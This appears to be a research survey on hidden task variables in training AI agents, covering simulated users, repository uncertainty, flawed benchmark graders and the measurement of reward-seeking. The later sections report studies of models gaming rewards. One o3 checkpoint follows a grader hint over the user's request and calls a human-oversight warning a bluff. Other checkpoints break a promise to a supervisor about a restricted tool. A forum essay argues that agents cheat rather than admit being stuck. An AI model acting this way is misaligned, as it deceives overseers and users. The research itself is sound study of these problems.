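An assistance game is a formal model of a human and a helper that doesn't know what the human wants. They share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions and only the human knows θ. The helper starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching what the human does and says. In simulated-user training, the user's profile plays the role of θ. The τ²-Bench model is especially similar to an assistance game, since the user and the agent can both act and a single reward depends on the final state.

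The human in an assistance game usually acts to maximize the shared reward, and so has a reason to be informative, whereas a simulated user follows its prompt, which may tell it to be unhelpful. One of the τ²-Bench personas, for example, is a retired librarian who shares information only when asked. The rewards can also differ. The θ in an assistance game can rank every outcome, so a slightly worse flight would still earn some reward, whereas τ-bench gives zero for anything but the one correct result.

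### Simulators that lose track of their goals

The grader's reward depends on the profile, so the simulator's replies need to be consistent with it. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang et al., 2025) splits user goals into parts and checks whether simulators keep to each one. Several open models failed on 10% to 40% of the parts. In one typical error, the profile called for returning one item and exchanging another, but the simulator asked to return both. An agent that does as it is asked then gets no reward, because the replies point to one value of z and the grader uses another. Giving the simulator an updated list of what it had achieved, and then training it to track this itself, raised success by up to 14.1 percentage points.

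Barres and colleagues had human reviewers look for similar mistakes. In 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones, the simulator made an error that prevented the agent from completing the task. The rate was 6% in the telephone setting, where the simulator could read facts from its mock phone and had less opportunity to make them up.

### Simulators that are too helpful

A simulator can also follow its profile perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Developers usually build simulators by prompting ordinary assistant models, which are trained to be clear and cooperative. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench tasks with real and simulated users. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people and 82.4% to 84.4% of those with simulated users, depending on which of three frontier models played the user. Scores from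 simulated customers, including the 85% above, may overstate how well agents would do with real ones.

A simulator whose messages sound human may still be easier or harder for an agent to deal with than a real user. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a simulator to write messages that a judge could not tell from a real user's. In chat conversations, human evaluators picked its message over the real one 57% of the time. This test covers one message at a time, so it can't show whether the simulator would reveal a budget as readily as a person would over a whole conversation.

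Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations and on users' own accounts of why they sent each message. They then used RL to teach it 13 behaviours seen in real users, such as keeping their criteria to themselves, gradually changing their requirements and refusing to clarify. On τ-bench, the agent's success rate with purpose-built simulators was within 10.3 points of its rate with people. When general-purpose models simulated the users, the gap was at least 14.9 points, in some cases because the models made the tasks too hard.

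### Learning the user or the simulator

An agent trained with one simulator could learn that simulator's habits instead of how to find out what people want. In the travel example, suppose the simulator always objects to the price first if a flight is over budget. The agent would learn that if the first complaint is about the hour, the traveller can afford £250. This inference is correct in training, but it fails with a person who mentions the hour first even though the flight is over budget. If there were also a four-hour midday flight for £240, the agent might book it for someone who has only £200.

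To check whether an agent has learned patterns specific to its simulator, researchers can train one agent with simulator A and another with simulator B, then test both agents with both simulators. If each agent outperforms the other with the simulator it was trained on, it has learned some of that simulator's patterns. Testing a single agent with a different simulator is less informative, because the new simulator may just be easier or harder.

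Qian and colleagues carried out half of this test. They usually trained agents with Qwen3-32B as the simulated user and tested them with GPT-4o, and the agents still improved considerably. Agents both trained and tested with GPT-4o generally did better. This may be because they had learned to handle GPT-4o's particular behavior or because GPT-4o is a better simulator to train with, and testing with only one simulator can't show which. Even the agents trained with Qwen3-32B had first imitated conversations with a GPT-4o user, so GPT-4o was not entirely new to them.

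They also tried two of the games with human players. The 4-billion-parameter agent scored 0.78 on Telepathy with people, up from 0.61 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o mostly answered yes, no or maybe, whereas people gave hints, such as that an event was in the past "but not that far". The agent could evidently use kinds of replies that were rare in its training. This result doesn't conflict with GPT-5.5's lower scores with real people on τ-bench, because these players treated the game as a joint effort, unlike an impatient customer.

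Phan and colleagues trained two agents with the same RL method in the UserRL gyms, one with GPT-5.5 as the user and the other with MIMESIS, then tested both with nine user models that neither had trained with. The MIMESIS-trained agent did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It led by 4.3 points with GPT-5.6, even though training with a closely related model might have helped the other agent.

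This is good evidence that the choice of simulator affects how well an agent adapts to new users. But all nine test users were language models, so the gain with people could be larger or smaller. The comparison also didn't measure how much either agent would have gained from being tested with its own training partner.

In a further experiment, a coaching model read the simulator's private thoughts and next reply, then wrote a note on how the agent could have responded better. Training favoured the words in the agent's response that became more likely once a copy of the agent read the note. This raised the average to 31.1. As with Humplik and colleagues' belief network, the hidden information guides training but the finished agent never receives it.

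### Rewards from the simulated user

In τ-bench, a fixed rule calculates the reward from the profile. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) instead has the simulated user grade the assistant. Before each reply, the simulator writes a private evaluation with a rating from 1 to 5, a short thought and a note on whether the assistant followed the instruction. The assistant sees only the reply. A user who privately rates an answer 2 out of 5 may only ask for something different, so the assistant has to infer from that request that its answer was poor.

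The simulators were trained on about 130,000 real conversations. The logs contain no private ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated them. The simulators' ratings had correlations of 0.38 to 0.40 with scores that people had given in 909 other conversations, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for ordinary models prompted to play a user. The private ratings thus carry some information about what people think, but they are a noisy substitute for people's own ratings.

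Naous and colleagues then used the ratings as the reward for training a small assistant. It met 41.4% of the requirements on a set of user tasks, up from 28.8% before training. With the same simulator and a separate model as judge, it met 41.1%, a difference within the variation between test runs. The main benefit of omitting the judge is therefore that it cut the computation by more than half. The assistant gave a single response to each written task in the test, so the results don't show whether it had become better at drawing out a hidden goal.

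In this design, the simulator supplies both the evidence about the user's intent and the reward. If it is biased toward approval, its replies and ratings will both be too favorable, and nothing else in the training environment would correct the error.

### When simulated users disagree

Developers train an agent in many environments, and the simulated users in them may expect different things. The forum essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that these differences could help explain why models cheat on tasks instead of admitting they are stuck, though it calls this explanation speculative.

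In training environments with no user, an agent that stops to report a problem earns nothing, so training favours carrying on. Developers can add tasks that reward the agent for reporting a problem, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. But if these tasks are all short, the agent may learn that giving up is acceptable only early on, and that after hours of work only finishing earns a reward.

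Adding more simulated users may not solve this, because different companies build the environments. One company may reward a clarifying question, another may reward a sensible assumption, and a third may not have considered the issue. The agent would then have no general rule to learn. Its best policy would be to recognize the environment and do what that environment rewards, which is a form of reward-seeking. If it couldn't recognize the environment, it would do best to continue with the task.

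Suppose a stuck agent gets a reward of 1 for admitting failure in 20% of environments and 0 in the rest, and an average of 0.3 for pressing on in any environment. Always admitting failure averages 0.2, and always pressing on averages 0.3. An agent that recognizes the environment can admit failure in the 20% where that is rewarded and press on in the rest, for an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

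The conclusion depends on how much the environments conflict, and the author admits to having "no direct evidence" that they do. It also assumes that the agent can't learn during the conversation what a user expects. If early replies reveal whether the user welcomes questions, the user's expectations are another hidden task variable, and training would reward the agent for inferring them. The UserRL experiments do not test the argument well, because their gyms share one interface and, during RL, one simulator model. The author suggests reading the training environments as a more direct check, and bets that a team of four to ten people with access to an unbiased 10% to 20% of them could probably find the cause within two months.

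## Unknown repository and environment state

Even when a user has fully explained what they want, a coding agent starts work without knowing what is in the repository, such as which file contains the bug, which libraries the project uses, or how to run the tests. Formally, this is the same as not knowing part of the task, but it is usually much easier to resolve because the agent can read the files.

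### Folding the repository into z

Let f be the contents of the repository when a trial starts. The output of each command depends on f, and f differs between trials, so we can include f in the task variable z. More generally, *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2016) proves that if a problem's only hidden variable stays constant, the problem is equivalent to a collection of MDPs, one for each value of that variable. The proof extends to hidden variables that change deterministically. This covers a repository that the agent edits, because f and the agent's edits determine its contents at any later point.

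A coding agent with a complete instruction faces a problem close to the one in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013), where all instances share a reward function and a hidden parameter changes only the dynamics. AdA faced a similar problem when it could see its goal but not all the rules.

This construction is general enough to explain little about how an agent learns. We could equally describe the pot in the small kitchen as an unobserved part of the starting state. How the agent can find out the missing fact, and how much effort that takes, matter more.

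### Two date libraries

Suppose an issue asks for invoices to fall due one calendar month after they are issued. The project is written in JavaScript and handles dates with either Moment or Luxon, two libraries that do much the same job with different commands. In a Moment project, a correct repair is

`due = issued.clone().add(1, 'month')`

The agent has to copy the date first, because Moment's `add` would otherwise change the issue date too. Luxon never changes the original date, so the repair there is

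`due = issued.plus({ months: 1 })`

Each line causes an error in the other kind of project. The library is therefore a hidden task variable at the start of the trial, even though the instruction is clear about what the user wants.

If the two libraries are equally common, an agent that writes the repair without checking which one the project uses is right half the time. It could instead search `package.json`, where a JavaScript project lists its libraries. Some projects list both while they replace one with the other, so suppose the search misleads the agent once in 1,000 searches. A single command then raises the agent's belief in the correct library from 0.5 to 0.999.

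In the two-armed bandit, each result multiplies or divides the odds by 9. To pass a probability of 0.999, the agent needs four more results favouring one arm than the other, which takes about five pulls on average. It also has to see the reward from each pull, whereas the text search needs no reward.

The rule for asking a user, q(1 − p) > c, also applies to looking something up. With p = 0.5, a search with q = 0.999 and c = 0.01 adds about 0.49 to the expected result, while a question to a user with q = 0.6 and c = 0.1 adds 0.20. After the search, the agent is in nearly the same position as a multi-task policy that received the library's name as an input.

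*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the results of an agent's actions, similarly separates models of the external environment, such as a repository, from models of the user's preferences and intentions. An agent can read the repository's files at any time, but the user may be away or may not have decided what they want.

### Finding the right file

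The date library was easy to identify because the agent knew where to look. In *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) measured how well models search for the relevant files. They gave five small open models a bug report or feature request and the repository as it was just before the human fix. The models could list, search and read files but not change them, and had ten minutes to name the files that needed editing. The correct files were those the fix changed.

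One set of 499 tasks came from 12 repositories averaging about 3,900 files each, and another set of 500 came from 153 smaller repositories. The table shows how often a model's first three guesses included at least one correct file.

| Model | Steps, 12 repositories | Found a correct file | Steps, 153 repositories | Found a correct file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 27.0 | 77.6% | 18.3 | 84.0% |
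| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 8.3 | 73.1% | 7.3 | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.8 | 69.3% | 4.7 | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.3 | 67.7% | 5.2 | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 64.5% | 3.3 | 65.4% |

Three or four commands were enough to find a correct file in about 65% of tasks. The best model did better but used many times more steps. Because each row is a different model, the table doesn't show how much of the best model's lead came from searching longer. Finding every relevant file was harder. GLM-4.7-Flash named exactly the right set in 57% of the first group of tasks and 43% of the second. *SWE-Explore*, a benchmark of 848 issues, similarly found that modern methods are good at locating files but differ in how well they find the relevant lines.

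RL can improve this skill. *CodeScout* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) prepared 39,000 search tasks from 128 repositories and trained small models on some of them. The agent had an ordinary command line and four to six turns. It then named the files, modules and functions to edit, and its reward depended on how well each list matched the human fix. It got no reward while searching, like a coding agent that receives its test results at the end. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) also scores only the final answer.

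None of the training repositories appeared in the tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score for finding files from 43.1 to 68.6 out of 100, and its score for finding functions from 16.1 to 40.3. The model used a range of commands early in training, but after about 200 steps it relied almost entirely on two, one that searches for text and one that prints chosen lines. It had learned a way of searching that worked in unfamiliar repositories, much as a meta-RL agent learns to explore unfamiliar tasks.

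In early experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model often used up its turns without submitting an answer, and training collapsed until Sutawika and colleagues added a bonus for finishing on the last permitted turn. GPT-5, which they tested without further training, had the same problem. Its score for finding files was 3.2 without a reminder to submit an answer and 78.2 with one.

Knowing where to edit helps a coding model only modestly. When Sutawika and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter model the locations their agent had found, the share of issues it solved rose from 45.2% to 46.0%. With perfect locations, the model solved 52.0%.

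*ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the value of several kinds of missing information by giving agents one correct piece at a time on 1,243 programming tasks. For bug fixes, the average success rate across experiments was 23.2% with no help, 37.1% when the agent knew where to edit, and 67.3% when it had the tests its fix would need to pass.

Those tests help partly because the agent can run them, but the benefit fell by only 4% when Li, Jin and colleagues replaced the test code with a plain-language description of the requirements. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing more precisely what the fix had to do. In these tasks, uncertainty about the requirements hurt the agents' performance about three times as much as uncertainty about where to edit, and some of those requirements may not be in any file.

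### When reading is not enough

Some facts about a project are hard to learn from its files. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, point out that agents need operational knowledge, such as how to run the tests and which approaches have led to wrong fixes before. When Li, Jin and colleagues asked agents to reproduce bugs, the agents failed to work out how to run the project in 11.5% of cases.

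Consider a test that fails in 10% of runs, perhaps because two parts of the program occasionally finish in the wrong order. The agent edits the code and thinks there is an even chance that it has removed the cause. If the test then passes ten times in a row, Bayes' rule gives

p(fixed | ten passes) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.74.

The agent needs 28 passes in a row to reach a probability of 0.95 that the cause is gone, while a single failure proves that it is still there, assuming nothing else makes the test fail. Rerunning the test is much more like pulling a bandit arm than searching for a library's name, except that the agent sees whether the test passed, not whether it has earned a reward.

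Training may give the agent little reason to run the test that often. If the grader runs it once, a patch that fixes nothing still passes 90% of the time. An agent that stops after its first edit has an expected reward of 0.95, so further checking could add at most 0.05. The project's developers, who run the test every day, would benefit much more from the extra runs.

An undocumented limit on an outside service may be risky or impossible to test. Suppose a program has to send 100 requests a minute, and the service rejects requests above some unknown rate. The agent only needs to know whether the limit is below 100. It could test that rate, but this might get the user's account blocked, and in a sandbox with no network access it can't test at all. It could instead write a program that slows down whenever the service rejects a request. If occasional delays don't matter, this program works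 well under any limit, so the limit is no longer a hidden task variable.

Suppose an agent has to add a file to a project with 40 files, of which 20 report errors by raising an exception and 20 by returning an error code. The agent can read all 40 correctly and still not know which convention to follow, because it doesn't know the maintainers' preference, which is part of the reward function. The project's history may provide some evidence, for example if the ten newest files all raise exceptions. Otherwise the agent has to ask or guess.

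A convention that the whole project follows is easier to discover. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) planted 15 or 16 design rules in each of three artificial codebases and left evidence for every rule in the tests, the documentation or the structure of the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at identifying the rules, scoring 0.78 out of 1. In the example with two conventions, surveying every file could still leave the agent at 50%.

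The three questions about hidden variables separate these cases.

| Unknown variable | Fixed within a trial, different between trials | Affects the best behaviour | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date library | Yes | Yes | Observation, from one search |
| Cause of the intermittent failure | Yes | Yes, but weakly if the grader runs the test once | Observation, from many runs |
| Service limit | Usually | Only if the program might exceed it and can't adapt | Observation, if the agent can reach the service |
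| Preferred way to report errors | Yes | Only if a reviewer or grader checks it | A maintainer's answer, or the project's history |

### Seeing everything and still being uncertain

An agent can have access to every relevant file and still misunderstand the project. Sapunov gave models 20 actions to explore each codebase of 27 to 30 modules and asked them to map the dependencies between modules. About a third of the dependencies did not appear in import statements, so the models had to work out what the code did to find them.

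GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.68 out of 1 when it explored the files itself, but only 0.46 when it received the whole codebase at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.47 when it explored and 0.70 when it received everything. These results come from single runs on three small codebases, so the ranking of the models may not hold up. But even each model's better score was well short of a complete map, and Gemini fell short with the whole codebase available to it.

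Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain how this kind of uncertainty changes what an agent should do. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. A hand-drawn map at the entrance shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can read the map and go straight there, or look through the windows of one enclosure after another, which takes longer and works 95% of the time.

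The robot learns to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so going straight to the otters is best there. A new zoo's map is drawn in a different style. If the robot would misread more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is more reliable. The new map still shows where the otters are, but the robot has seen too few maps to be sure of reading it correctly.

Ghosh and colleagues express this as a POMDP. Let D be everything the agent learned from its training environments. Many different MDPs, M, are compatible with D, and they disagree about what happens in environments the agent has never visited. If p(M | D) is the probability of each one, a policy's expected return in a new environment is

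Σ_M p(M | D) × J_M(π),

where J_M(π) is the return of policy π in M. This is the return the policy would get if someone drew M from that distribution before each episode and didn't tell the agent which one they had drawn. The hidden state is the pair (M, s), as in meta-RL, although the agent observes s completely. They call this the epistemic POMDP, because what is hidden comes from the limits of the agent's knowledge.

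In general, the best policy for a new environment uses memory, because what happens during the episode is evidence about M. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to name the item of clothing in a picture and can keep guessing until it is right, losing one point for each mistake. Suppose the agent assigns a new picture probabilities of 0.7 for a shirt, 0.2 for a coat and 0.1 for a dress, and the episode ends after 20 guesses.

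An agent that rules out each wrong answer loses 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, while one that always gives its most likely answer loses 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. A standard RL algorithm learned the second behavior. It had learned the right answer to every training picture, so it never needed a second guess during training.

The same paper tests the idea on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trained four policies on different but overlapping samples of the levels, penalized them for disagreeing, and combined them into one. On new levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO, a standard RL algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and the two did equally well in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO got worse at new levels as it trained and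 ended up scoring below the random policy it had started with.

These experiments date from 2021 and used small networks that played from images. They support the claim that accounting for uncertainty helps an agent in new environments. They are weaker evidence for the value of adapting during an episode, because LEEP's policies have no memory. LEEP deals with uncertainty by keeping several actions likely, so it is less apt to repeat a mistake.

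The argument applies directly to agents that are told their task. Suppose the invoice project uses a date library that the company wrote itself instead of Moment or Luxon. The agent has a clear instruction and can read the library's source code, but it may still misjudge whether `shift(issued, 1)` alters the original date. It could find out by running the function once. This is like looking through the window, and it is worth doing even though an agent that understood the code perfectly would never need to.

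But the result describes the best behaviour in a new environment, which may differ from the behaviour that training produces. If an agent practises on a few projects until it has memorized them, checking only wastes a step, and training will discourage it. Training on many projects makes memorizing less useful. The larger CodeScout model trained on 9,600 tasks in 300 batches of 32, so it saw each task once. It could not have memorized the answers, although it saw the same 128 repositories repeatedly.

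A language model is also trained on a great deal of public code before RL begins, so it probably has little uncertainty about Moment. It should be more uncertain about private code. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same repairs in two versions of a project, one built on Moment and the other on a copy with unfamiliar function names, and counting how often the agent runs a quick check before answering.

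## Grading criteria the instruction omits

An agent that has a clear instruction and understands the codebase may still not know what will be rewarded. In training, the reward comes from a grader, which can be a set of tests, a rubric or another model. The grader's criteria may differ from the wording of the instruction and from what the person who wrote it wanted.

### Words, wishes and rewards

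Suppose again that an issue asks for invoices to be due one calendar month after they are issued. February has no 31st, so the issue doesn't specify when an invoice from 31 January is due. The Moment and Luxon libraries give 28 February, while JavaScript's built-in dates roll over to 3 March. The user wants 28 February but hasn't thought to say so. The hidden tests call a function named `dueDate`, which the issue doesn't mention, and they check only invoices from the middle of a month.

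| Patch | Fits the issue | Right for the user | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 28 February, function named `dueDate` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stops at 28 February, function named `getDueDate` | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rolls over to 3 March, function named `dueDate` | Yes | No | Yes |
| Returns stored answers for the tested invoices only, function named `dueDate` | No | No | Yes |

The user would be equally happy with either function name, but a solution that uses `getDueDate` gets no reward because the tests call the function by the other name. A solution that rolls the date over to 3 March gets the full reward, even though it gives some customers the wrong date.

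The task variable z determines the reward function, so in training it includes the grader's criteria, g, whatever the user had in mind. If u is what the user wants and x is the instruction, the agent's belief about the criteria is

p(g | x) = Σ_u p(g | u, x) × p(u | x).

The factor p(u | x) depends on how well the instruction conveys the user's wishes, and an underspecified instruction spreads the probability over several values of u. The factor p(g | u, x) depends on how closely the grader follows those wishes. If the grader follows them only loosely, part of the rewarded task stays hidden even from an agent that knows exactly what the user wants.

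Asking the user can't reveal that part of the grading criteria. If five function names are equally plausible, the agent has a one-in-five chance of picking the one in the tests, and a user who has never seen the tests can't improve those odds. In the rule for asking, q(1 − p) > c, q is therefore zero.

### Unstated requirements in SWE-Bench Verified

SWE-Bench Verified was supposed to contain no tasks graded on criteria the instruction omits. Each task comes from a real fix in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the hidden tests for the new behaviour come from the same fix. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 made it into the benchmark.

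OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the description left out. In another 18.8%, they checked functions that the description didn't ask for. A further 5.1% had other serious faults.

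These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only the tasks that o3 solved least reliably, and faulty tests make models fail. The two kinds of unstated requirement affected about 75 tasks, or 15% of the full 500. The true figure could be higher, because the audit didn't check the other 362 tasks.

One example of an unstated detail comes from pylint, a Python code checker. A user complained that its diagram generator ignored type hints, so a parameter declared as `a: str = None` did not appear as a string. The project's fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. If an agent's patch reads the type hints correctly but has no function with that name, the test file fails with an import error. An agent could not infer the name from the issue, and the user had no reason to care about it.

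The example of an unstated function comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves xⁿ = a mod p, which means finding each x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. When a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The task description covers only this bug. The tests come from a fix that also resolved two other issues, and they check all three. Models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed on the other requests, which they had not been given.

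Some models pass tests like these anyway, because they have memorized parts of the original project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model had learned the grader's criterion in earlier training.

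### A replacement with similar faults

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

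The filter screened every public task, so this estimate applies to the whole public set, but neither review would have caught a fault that the filter missed.

The investigating agents had access to the repositories, so they could separate ambiguity that a solver could resolve by reading nearby code from requirements that nobody could have inferred. In the invoice project, for example, an agent could reasonably guess `dueDate` if every similar function had a name like `taxDate` or `shipDate`, but could only guess blindly if the names followed no pattern.

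OpenAI sorted the faults into four main groups. Two of them, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, match the main problems in the earlier audit. The third is misleading prompts, which point towards behaviour that the tests reject. The fourth is tests with low coverage, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the investigating agents named it in 4.1%. An audit limited to tasks that a model often fails, like the SWE-Bench Verified audit, would tend to miss this problem, because weak tests make tasks easier to pass.

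Both audits concern benchmarks, so they don't measure how common these faults are in companies' private training data. They do show how the faults arise. Developers write issues and tests for one another, often after a long discussion, and the tests are meant to validate one particular change. A training set built from the same material can inherit the same mismatches. Amazon's coding tasks also combine an issue, a repository and a set of tests.

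An agent trained on such tasks can sometimes be rewarded for a lucky guess. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the invoice task and picks one of the five function names at random each time. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, and GRPO then reinforces whatever that attempt did. The name won't help in the next task, but a habit that helps to predict tests in general, such as copying the project's naming style or looking for files that reveal the criteria, would continue to increase reward.

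### What counts as reward-seeking

An agent that can't see the grading criteria can still form beliefs about them and act on those beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as more reward-seeking the more its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns the grader's approval. The model must also have some internal representation of the grader. Graders include those used in evaluations and the monitors of deployed models. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that want it to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a narrower, classic type of reward-seeker, an AI that wants high reward on the current episode.

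A model can earn a high reward without being reward-seeking. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an RL agent with no concept of a grader learned to go round in circles and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. A coding model could pick up a habit of skipping difficult tests in the same way. If it kept skipping them after learning that the grader penalizes this, it would be acting from habit, because a reward-seeking model would stop.

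When the user's request and the grading criteria call for the same behavior, a model that follows the user behaves just like one that follows the grader. Experiments on reward-seeking therefore need cases where the request and the criteria conflict.

### A number and a hint

The online post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* uses a very simple conflict of this kind. The prompt asks the model for an even number, while a separate field indicates that an odd number earns the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example with the roles reversed. The user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

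The post compares three versions of o3. Two are checkpoints, or saved copies, from an early and a late stage of RL that aimed only to improve the model's capabilities. The third is the o3 that OpenAI released, which had also gone through safety training. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two across different wordings of the instructions, though the wording had a large effect on the rates.

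The experimenters renamed the field to test whether the model was confused or had followed the hint simply because it stood out. The model did not follow the hint when the field was named "cost" or "loss", and over the course of training it increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade". By the end of this training, it also followed a hint written in brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, after decoding it purely by reasoning. A confused model would be unlikely to respond to the field's name in this way or to decode such a hint.

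The model may have taken the hint for an instruction, which is harder to rule out. Whoever wrote the prompt also wrote the reward field, and a model might treat that field as the better guide to what the writer wants. Changing the names doesn't settle this, because an obedient model would read "cost" next to "odd" as an instruction to avoid odd numbers. A better test is to tell the model outright that following the hint is unwanted and misaligned. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time, even as these statements became more emphatic.

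The model also did so in some runs where the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation. It sometimes decided in its reasoning that the warning was a bluff. Hints in prompts generally have this weakness, because the experimenter can't be sure which parts of the prompt the model believes.

Højmark and colleagues had the same problem comparing checkpoints this way. Their prompts stated that the grader preferred one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The early and late o3 checkpoints both leaned towards the grader's preference, but which one leaned further depended on where in the prompt the statement appeared. In five other tests without finetuning, the early checkpoint scored higher in two, the late one in two, and they tied in one. The trend in the number game may therefore not hold for other prompts.

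GPT-5.5 was even less stable. In one version of the prompt, it favoured the grader over the two rivals by 19 and 40 percentage points. When the prompt also included a short label that tends to make models reason about whether they are being tested, GPT-5.5 leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preference into the model's weights instead of stating it in the prompt. They used synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, training manuals and academic papers, that present a false claim as true. The model under study is then trained to predict this text, much as it was earlier trained on ordinary documents. The documents in this study describe what a grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on this information, so the model has no behaviour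 to imitate.

Changing one belief at a time didn't work, because the model inferred other beliefs from the changed one. The researchers call this belief transfer. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents in which EU law requires a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aims only to please users might learn that graders reward a style and infer that users like it too.

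Their solution is to train two copies of the same model on opposite claims about two parties. In the first copy's documents, the grader G prefers a feature f, such as single quotes, and a rival authority D prefers the alternative, ¬f. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often f appears:

grader gap = rate of f when (G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate of f when (G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

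The gap is 1 − 0 = 1 if the model always follows the grader and 0 − 1 = −1 if it always follows the rival. A model that ignores both and has a fixed preference for single quotes has a gap of zero, however strong the preference.

The main experiments used three choices of Python style that don't affect whether a program is correct. A model can build a list with a compact expression, called a comprehension, or with an explicit loop. It can use single or double quotes. It can catch errors and continue, or let the program fail immediately. The four authorities were the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should have little effect on a coding model, a fictional EU law. With six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions, the experiments required 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint.

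### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, none of which had gone through safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the competing authority was the user, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

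The gap between the grader and the user clearly grew in a set of short Python tasks, but it grew much less in a set of longer exercises where the model works with tools. It probably shrank in a test that combined code with an ethical dilemma.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task it could complete only by using a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

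| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Switching the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. Before any finetuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards completion, and only the opposite belief changed its behaviour much. This would make sense if capabilities training had already led the model to expect rewards for finishing tasks. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

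### Models with known preferences

A large gap is informative only if the method can tell different kinds of models apart. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which moved the model towards users but did not fully reverse the original gpt-oss-120b's preference for the grader.

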